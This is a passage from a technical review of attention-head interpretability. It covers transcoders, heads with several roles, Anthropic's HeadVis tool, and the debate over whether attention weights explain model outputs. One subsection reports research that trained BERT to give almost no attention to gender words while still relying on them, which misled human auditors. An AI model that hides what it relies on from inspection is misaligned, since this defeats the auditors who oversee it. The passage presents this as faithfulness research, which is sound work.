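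Some of the new heads did implement single rules of this sort, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this more to the training than to the idea. The layer was hard to scale to large numbers of heads, had many settings to choose, and had no clear measure of which version was better. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers a related design by the research group OpenMOSS, a replacement for the small public model Qwen3-1.7B. It includes sparse attention units and lists the pairs of query and key features behind each one.

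Multitoken transcoders worked better. They keep the original model's attention patterns and learn features that combine them. Each feature $f$ has its own mixture of the layer's heads:

$$A^{(f)} = \sum_h c_{fh}\, A^{(h)}$$

The coefficients $c_{fh}$ can be negative. In the example above, a feature could therefore subtract the second head's pattern from the first head's and leave "cat" without "black". Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 such features on an 18-layer model. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. Induction features were mainly mixtures of known induction heads, and these mixtures were often nearly identical. Many features added attention to the current token and subtracted attention to the previous one, and the team did not know what this was for.

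They then restricted each feature to a single head. Reaching the same accuracy usually required two to four times as many active features, and the features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. A model with fewer options normally fits worse, so the need for more features is by itself weak evidence about how heads divide their work. The loss of readability is stronger evidence, because extra freedom alone would not make features easier to understand.

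Behaviours may be spread across layers as well. An autoencoder trained jointly on the values from layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same accuracy. The team picked these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the two layers may have more in common than most pairs.

Multitoken transcoders inherit the attention patterns, so they can't explain why heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns by building each one from simple query-key features, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. No version reproduced the patterns well with a reasonable number of features. Around a thousand induction features, including ones for surnames and for words about directions, accounted for nearly all of what the reconstructions captured, and adding more features did not help. They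 suspected that single directions were too simple and moved on to features with several.

Where a head attends and what it moves also seem to be linked, so studying them separately may miss part of the structure. Features that captured both were somewhat easier to interpret than features that captured only what the head moves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found a similar link in the weights of a small model. When either of two components of the key weights in one layer mattered, the same four components of the value weights were the most likely to matter too. That study did not examine how components in different layers work together.

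For a particular prediction, it's possible to calculate how much each head contributes to a link between two features. If feature $s$ is active at position $j$ and feature $t$ is active at position $i$ in the next layer, Kamath and colleagues calculate head $h$'s share of the link as

$$a_s\, a_t \,\big( v_t^\top W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, v_s \big)\, A^{(h)}_{ij}$$

This "head loading" depends on both the attention weight and how much of $s$ the head turns into $t$. A head with a bright square at $(i, j)$ has a loading near zero if it moves something unrelated to these two features, and a negative loading if it weakens the link between them.

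They used head loadings on a text in which Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Sally". To stop the repetition, they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", in the heads with the highest loadings. The model then suggested common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the patterns of the remaining heads. They attribute the difference to heads in later layers, which start attending to "Sally" when other heads stop. A head's pattern without any intervention may therefore not show that it can take over from other heads.

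## Does a head do the same thing on every text?

Researchers often name a head after what it does on a few prompts chosen to bring out one behaviour. On other texts, the head may do something unrelated, or the named behaviour may be a special case of a more general one. The patterns on the chosen prompts look the same either way.

Kamath and colleagues label each head in their diagrams by the role it plays on the given prompt, and warn that they don't expect it to play only that role on other prompts. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) complain that labeling heads this way has produced an ever-growing list of names that doesn't show how the heads relate to one another. They propose describing each head by the main directions that its query-key and OV matrices respond to, which would place heads on a continuous map.

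### Heads that outgrew their labels

Successor heads turn an item in a sequence into the next one, so attending to "Monday" makes "Tuesday" more likely. The 2023 paper that described these heads found that some also copy tokens or help form acronyms.

A head in a small four-layer model trained on web text and code shows an even wider mix of behaviours. Researchers sorted about 5 million rows of its attention patterns. Most often it attended to the last few tokens, and next most often it was idle. In other places it acted as an induction head, or attended from one indented line of code to an earlier line with a deeper indent. To check that these behaviours affected the model's predictions, the researchers forced the head to attend only to BOS at the relevant token. The share of prompts where the model's top prediction was correct fell from 93% to 25% for induction, from 100% to 4% for indentation,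 and from 100% to 80% for previous-token attention.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small does more than one thing. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of each layer's heads, then inspected the ten features that depended most on each head. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

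Kissane and colleagues checked one head, L10H2, without using the autoencoders. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the jumble of characters that follows "pic.twitter.com/". They removed each head in layer 10 in turn, and removing L10H2 had the largest effect on both tasks. The 90% figure is less certain, because it depends on a person's judgement of which features are related. They acknowledge that ten features can look unrelated when they share a purpose too abstract to notice from a small sample.

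Two heads with the same label can also respond to different texts. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. L5H5 has an induction score of about 0.7 when only one token matches. L5H1 scores under 0.3 in that case, but over 0.7 when two or more tokens in a row match. Kissane and colleagues then took real passages with longer matches and replaced a token so that only one token still matched. L5H1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43.

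Sometimes a wider set of texts makes a head look simpler. *Interpretability in the Wild* called L10H7 in GPT-2 small a "negative name mover" because it lowered the probability of the correct name in sentences about two people. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text and found a more general behavior. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends to that word and makes it less likely. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends from "and" to "love" and suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

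To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, they built a version that could use only the 5% of earlier tokens the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the probability of the token it attended to. This version reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The old label was accurate for its task, but it described a small part of what the head does. An attention plot wouldn't have corrected the label, because the square from "and" to "love" looks the same whether the head copies "love" or suppresses it.

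### A tool for looking across many texts

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool that Anthropic built to study heads over a broad range of text. They use it on four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. HeadVis combines several views:

| View | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Scatterplot of heads | Every head, placed by two measures such as layer and induction score |
| Sample texts | Each token coloured by the largest weight it gives, with the targets visible on hovering |
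| PCA plots | The head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs |
| Top tokens | The query and key tokens with the highest average attention |
| Custom text | The head's pattern on any text the user types |
| QK and OV attribution | The features behind one attention score, and those behind what the head moves |
| Head ranking | The heads that attend most strongly between two chosen tokens |

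Anthropic's public *headvis* code sorts sample texts into ten groups by how strongly the head attends in them, so users can check weak examples as well as the strongest ones. When it calculates the largest weight for each token, it leaves out the first row and column of the attention pattern so that an attention sink doesn't hide the other weights. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a version on Neuronpedia that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

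### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues found their first head on the scatterplot by its high induction score, which they measured on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. Induction heads in early layers often matched only identical tokens, while those in middle layers also matched related tokens.

On one poem, the head attended from the end of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", as any induction head would. But it attended most strongly from the two tokens of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before.

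QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, showed why. The most important pair joined a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In a literal induction head, the equivalent pair would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". The OV circuit copied the line break just as a literal induction head's would, so this head differed only in having a looser matching rule.

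This head predicts that the line will end after "gleam", as it did after "dream". A reader could mistake the bright square for a sign that the head helps the model choose rhyming words, but "gleam" is already in the text when the head attends.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words with their translations, opposites with each other, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. An induction score misses these matches because it counts only identical tokens.

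### A head with three unrelated jobs

The second head is in an early layer. Previous research on how the model decides when to start a new line had identified it as a line-width head. It attends from one line break to the previous one, and helps to work out how many characters the line contains. The sample texts in HeadVis showed two more behaviours:

| Behaviour | Example | Where the head attends |
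|---|---|---|
| Line widths | Two line breaks in a text | From the later line break to the earlier one |
| Years | "1776", split into "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

In both of the new examples, the head attends one token back. On a text with many dates and long words but few line breaks, its pattern could look like a patchy previous-token line. On a text with no line breaks, the pattern would not show the behavior the head is named for.

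Luger and colleagues used PCA to check whether the differences existed inside the head or only in the text. They plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens, but PCA didn't use those rules, so the rules didn't create the clusters.

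This is good evidence that the head has three behaviours, but PCA shows only the directions in which vectors vary most. Two clusters may differ in ways that don't affect the attention scores, and two behaviours may overlap in the plot but differ in directions the plot leaves out. A stricter test would be to build three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and check that their combined output matches the original's. Luger and colleagues suggest this but have not done it.

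They also found it easier to recognise a head's job than to describe its limits. When the text contained a year, QK attribution matched a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed. This suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits them all this way. But when the researchers tried every year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the sample texts nor the attributions had indicated this cutoff, so a label such as "joins the parts of a year" would be wrong for the years 1987 to 1999.

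### One general job, or many similar ones?

Kamath and colleagues first noticed the third head while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question. The question was when World War II ended, and options A, B and C were 1776, 1945 and 1865. They found "correct answer" features at the token for 1945, and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question at the end of the prompt. The two sets of features matched in a few heads, which attended to the right option and copied its letter. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed.

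The constant part of these heads' queries also favoured correct answers, so the heads tended to attend to correct answers whether or not the text was a multiple-choice question. This already suggested that they had a wider role.

In HeadVis, none of this head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. They included a dialogue between two speakers and a function that classifies the sentiment of a text. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the examples had in common, and the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters.

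QK and OV attribution showed that the OV circuit always copied something stored at the attended token. The important key-side features marked some content as relevant, and the important query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce content with that mark. But the features varied from text to text. For example, the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the sentiment key feature. The head could therefore have one general function, or many separate functions that follow the same template.

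Luger and colleagues looked for evidence in the head's weights. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and searched for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in contexts other than multiple-choice questions. These features were almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the key matrix had made their directions similar. The query matrix did the same for the query-side features. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely linked to a year feature were all about years.

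Their best guess is that the head has one job, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what it is about to mention. They are unsure because they examined only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. They also lack a description precise enough to test on every sample text, so they can say only that what they have seen fits a loose template.

The last reason is the most serious. Almost anything a model is about to repeat could count as "relevant", so it's hard to imagine an example that would contradict the description. Kamath and colleagues describe a general job that allows firmer predictions. When a prompt asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, certain "concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana". With "red" in place of "yellow", they attended less, and a set of "discordance heads" attended more. The same heads reacted in the same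 way to 18+5=23 and 18+6=23. From the description "attend when the two items agree", we can predict what a head should do on a new subject, and a single clear exception would count against it.

A head whose features change from text to text may still be doing the same thing on each. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find the connections that five small models need for a copying task. The search found different connections for common and rare tokens. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a shared core of connections recovered at least 99% of the performance. A search can therefore find different connections on different texts even when the underlying computation is the same. However, the study compared connections between whole components, while the doubt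 about the answer-selection head concerns features inside a single head.

Even if the head has only one job, Kissane and colleagues' method might count it as having several, because its top features would probably look unrelated. Some of the 90% of heads they counted as having several jobs could be like this.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head is in a middle layer, and its top tokens are mostly places, with some people and teams. In one text, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for, which doesn't fit the obvious guess that the head links things that belong together.

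Luger and colleagues tested the head on their own sentences. It attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although Modrić had played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, when one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the four cities in that country. This would happen about 20% of the time by chance.

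The cause is visible in the queries and keys. The researchers calculated the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key matrices turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

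The head thus lowers the scores of the cities that belong, and softmax then shifts weight to the foreign city. Suppose that four cities from the same country each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. Ignoring all other tokens, the foreign city would get a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. The foreign city's square is bright even though nothing about that city raised its score. Luger and colleagues call this behaviour same-set suppression.

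The rule doesn't explain everything the head does. Some of the head's strongest examples don't involve places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. The researchers believe they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

### Why the visible token misled

In one example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, which looked like noise. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast was the only other country it mentioned. QK attribution showed that the strongest pair joined a query feature for Ivory Coast with a key feature for Zambian things.

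Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the country:

| Country or city in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| The other 51 African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The head attends to "a" when the country doesn't match Zambia, and mostly stops when it does. But the typical mismatched country gets less than a third of the attention that Ivory Coast gets, so the mismatch can't fully explain Ivory Coast's 0.87.

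The researchers then asked how the word "a" came to carry a Zambian feature. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They used the head ranking to find an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambian features at "a". The later head's keys then read those features, which is K-composition, as in an induction head.

The attention plot was accurate, but a reader could not have explained the square from its two labels, "Ivory" and "a", and might have dismissed it as an error. Attention also ran in the opposite direction from the city sentences, where a country attended to the item that didn't fit. Here, the country that didn't fit attended to a position associated with the rest of the text.

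### Early layers, middle layers and the right unit

Tokens are a better guide to heads in early layers, where there has been less opportunity for information from other positions to be added to each vector. Once Luger and colleagues knew the line-width head's three functions, they could recognise them in one sample text after another. They needed features even to form a hypothesis about the answer-selection head, and they needed controlled sentences for the odd-one-out head. They say that patterns in middle layers are typically harder to read.

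Kissane and colleagues saw a similar trend in GPT-2 small. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly dealt with single tokens, word pairs and other simple features, while those in layers 4 to 9 dealt with increasingly abstract ones. Some of the simpler features returned in the last two layers. Neither study gives a firm rule for a given layer. Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated cleanly. The rhyming head was also fairly easy to read, although looser matching is more typical of middle layers.

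Luger and colleagues would like to replace heads with units that each do one thing, as transcoders do for feed-forward networks, but heads with several jobs are one obstacle. A neuron in a feed-forward network writes in a single direction, so if it has two jobs, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. A head can write each job's result in a different direction, so later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head works this way or shares its jobs with other heads.

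Another obstacle is attention superposition, in which several heads share a job. Luger and colleagues suspect it occurs, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) shows that it can occur in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the required calculations are known in advance. Some heads specialised in one calculation, some shared a calculation with other heads, and some contributed to several. Individual heads could look meaningless even when their combined output was exactly what the theory predicted.

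Even a unit with a single job may be too complicated to describe easily. Copying is one job, but its output differs for every token a head might copy. Current methods usually give each feature a single output direction, so they split such a job across many features. Kissane and colleagues, for example, found hundreds of induction features, each for one predicted token, such as "'board' is next". Luger and colleagues suspect that some heads can't be split into such simple parts without losing their function.

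Luger and colleagues also examined one pair of tokens at a time, which can hide rules that depend on how tokens compete for attention. A head might attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, because it gives the first kind higher scores. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B behaves this way, attending to BOS when there is no apostrophe. They do not know how common such heads are.

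## Do attention weights explain a model's output?

When a classifier labels a film review negative and gives most of its attention to the word "waste", the attention weights show where the layer took its information from. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether such weights also show why a model gave its answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

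Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only plausibility. Even an explanation that helps its users can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. It would help users make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

Tests of faithfulness intervene on a model and check whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. An explanation's scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated margin, and the model's training must have covered the altered states they create. Many experiments in the dispute over attention weights fail the second condition, so some of their results may reflect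 how models behave in unfamiliar states.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so there is always some input where the explanation fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer combined these vectors using weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turned the result into a prediction:

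$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

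They used two other measures of importance. The gradient shows how much a small change to a word would alter the output if the attention weights stayed fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. These are the averages for two of the tasks:

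| Task and predicted class | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Film review, positive | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hospital record, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital record, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the attention weights and the gradient rank a random pair of words in the same order just under 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher for the simple encoder in the last column, which processes each word separately. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the LSTM, which mixes information between words before attention is applied.

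Jain and Wallace acknowledge that τ may be lower for long texts, which contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But this noise should also lower the τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and either measure.

Next they shuffled the attention weights 100 times, keeping each word's vector the same. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on one word. For one negative film review, the model's output was 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the median change after shuffling was 0.006.

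Finally, they searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and for many texts the divergence came close to the maximum. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times.

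This can happen because the weights in the formula sum to 1, so the prediction depends on a weighted average of one number per word, $\theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose the LSTM has encoded the negative sentiment in hidden states throughout the review, so that "waste" and "was" both have a value of −4.6. Moving attention from one to the other then leaves the output at $\sigma(-4.6) = 0.01$.

Records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling changed those predictions a lot, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records strongly indicate the diagnosis and that no other words can replace them.

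### Removing the most attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. Their main models sorted questions by topic and reviews by star rating, attending first to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight in the second attention layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They repeated the test with a randomly chosen weight.

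In 7.6–12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the model's decision but removing a random sentence did not. The reverse was rarer, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in 84.2–89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

This large share is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it seems. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. Each sentence is a reason for the decision, even though removing any one wouldn't change it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) makes a similar point that if two parts of a model do the same job, removing either one makes that part look unimportant.

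Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another until the decision changed. Removing the items with the highest attention weights first usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking them by gradient often took fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results with the simple encoder.

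### The defence of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. They therefore did not show that any trained model would produce such weights, since a model must use the same parameters for every text.

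Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. If a review complains about both the plot and the acting, an explanation that cites only the plot is incomplete but not wrong. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each one to a single number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of attention weights give the same result.

They then tested whether learned weights are useful. For each task, they trained an LSTM whose attention was always uniform. They also trained a simpler network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights from various sources. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

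| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (IMDb) | Short reviews (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
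| Simple network, taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On two news tasks, uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). Because these tasks barely need learned attention, we can learn little about attention in general by altering the weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks from their later tests.

The simple network did better with attention weights from the LSTM than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights evidently mark words that are useful for the task. The test doesn't prove that the LSTM relied on those words, because the simple network made the predictions.

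The adversary in the last row is a complete LSTM, trained to match the original model's predictions while attending differently. It meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection because one set of parameters produces all its weights. One such model scored 0.906 on film reviews, with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights. But predictions drifted as the weights moved further from the original ones, and by more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

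On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were much worse guides than the original ones. The adversaries' weights in this test differed more from the originals than those of the film-review model just described, and on diabetes the adversarial LSTM scored only 0.690. Its weights may therefore have been poor guides partly because it was a worse model.

After this reply, Jain and Wallace's result supports a narrower conclusion than their title. A heatmap alone can't establish that a model made its prediction because of the highlighted words, since very different weights may give the same prediction, and a word's weight rank only loosely matches its effect on the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation. But the result doesn't show that learned weights are arbitrary or that they never pick out the words that matter.

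The answer also depends on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that shuffling the weights usually left the prediction unchanged when a model classified a single text, but not when it had to relate two texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace's question-answering results fit this pattern, since shuffling tended to change the answers to questions about CNN articles. Yet the weights agreed even less with gradients on these questions (τ = 0.20) than on film reviews, so weights can pass one test of faithfulness and do badly on another.

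### Training can make weights more or less faithful

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained an LSTM to identify who feels what about whom. After ordinary training on one of their tasks, the model's attention often missed the words that most affected its predictions. They then trained the attention weights to match words that people had marked as reasons. Performance improved by 4 to 8 points, and the weights better indicated which words the model relied on.

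Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give almost no attention to chosen words while still using them. BERT did this with hardly any loss of accuracy. The reported attention figures are averages over heads.

| Task | Words to hide | Accuracy without those words | Ordinary BERT: accuracy, attention to them | Retrained BERT: accuracy, attention to them |
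|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | Gender words | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of a person | Gender words | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a review | The whole review | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.6%, under 0.001% |

In the sentiment task, an unrelated Wikipedia sentence followed each review. The retrained model gave nearly all its attention to words that couldn't reveal the answer, but was still right nine times out of ten. Checking heads one by one would not have exposed the manipulation, because retraining that targeted the head most attentive to the informative words worked about as well. In simpler models, the informative words' vectors grew longer, which offset their tiny attention weights, or the encoder passed their information to neighbouring words.

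Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students biographies highlighted by attention weight and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary weights and for none with the misleading ones, although both models used gender. The sample was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

These models show that misleading attention weights can come from a working model as well as from a researcher's search. Someone trained the models to produce such weights, so the finding matters most when an auditor has to judge a model somebody else built. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading weights.

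### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

Apart from BERT, nearly all these models were small recurrent or feed-forward classifiers with one attention layer, or two in some of Serrano and Smith's. With one layer, a single set of weights combined the encoded words before the model produced its answer. A large transformer has hundreds of heads, and its residual stream and feed-forward networks also carry information to the output. We therefore can't use Jain and Wallace's correlations to judge how faithful any given transformer head is, but their warning applies more strongly to transformers because each head's weights are a smaller part of the computation.

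Attention sinks complicate tests that remove the most attended token, because removing a sink can break the model. The sink's high weight would then look like a faithful explanation of almost any answer. *Contribution Weights* (2026), which compares measures of token importance in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, leaves sink tokens out of its main removal tests for this reason.

Attention weights also can't distinguish support from opposition, because they are never negative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often this matters. They took the token $x^*$ with the largest weight, removed or masked it, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

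$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If $\Delta C$ is negative, confidence rose after the removal, so the token that seemed to explain the prediction had been lowering the model's confidence in it. Liu and colleagues call this a faithfulness violation. They also tried multiplying each weight by its gradient. The gradient shows whether raising the weight would raise or lower the output, and how strongly.

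| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the violations mostly to the weights' lack of a sign. But multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient alone, which adds no sign, also cut violations by more than a third on every dataset, so the raw weights often pointed to the wrong token as well. The models for answering questions about images included two transformers. Violations also became more common as the researchers added layers to the smaller text models, so the problem may be worse in deep networks.

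The copy-suppression head described in the previous section shows the same problem in a language model, because it lowers the probability of the words it attends to.

Two studies from 2026 compare attention with behaviour more directly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. Averaged over heads and layers, the forbidden word received a weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it, while "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Attention was nearly the same for opposite outcomes, which is the reverse of Jain and Wallace's finding. These averages could hide a few heads that behaved differently, though.

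Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four language models. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but no model improved overall at using earlier text. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did help. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence is limited. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens and ran the two Llama models with only two random seeds each. They also changed every head equally, which could help some heads and disrupt others.

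The more hopeful half of the 2019 debate, that attention weights carry some information about importance, also holds for transformers. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to predict which passages of a prompt influence a model's answer, meaning that the answer would become less likely without them. They give each passage $s$ the score

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

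where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they delete random passages from training examples and fit the scores to the effects. The same coefficients then work on new prompts without further deletions.

The coefficients can change which passage ranks first. In an invented example, head A gives 0.6 of its attention to passage 1 and 0.1 to passage 2, while head B gives 0.1 to passage 1 and 0.7 to passage 2. A plain average ranks passage 2 first, by 0.40 to 0.35. If the deletions show that only head A's attention predicts influence, head A's coefficient might be 1 and head B's 0, which would rank passage 1 first, by 0.6 to 0.1.

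Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that their method matches approaches that need many deletions for every new answer, even where a plain average over heads is quite inaccurate. They also improved the models' answers to questions by using the scores to cut unimportant text from prompts. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to a model that reasons about images, using one input for each of 1,152 heads.

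So the combined weights of many heads can predict which text an answer depends on, but only after experiments have established which heads to trust. These scores meet the agreement condition for one kind of intervention, removing text. They don't show what any particular head contributed to the answer.

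## How can a reading of a head be tested?

Any description of a head implies something that researchers can check. If a head attends to the previous token, it should do so on other texts too, and a program that attends to the previous token should be able to take its place. The four common tests are listed here with the weakest first:

| Test | Can rule out | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the head's pattern on new texts | A rule that fits only the texts that suggested it | A head that has no effect on the output |
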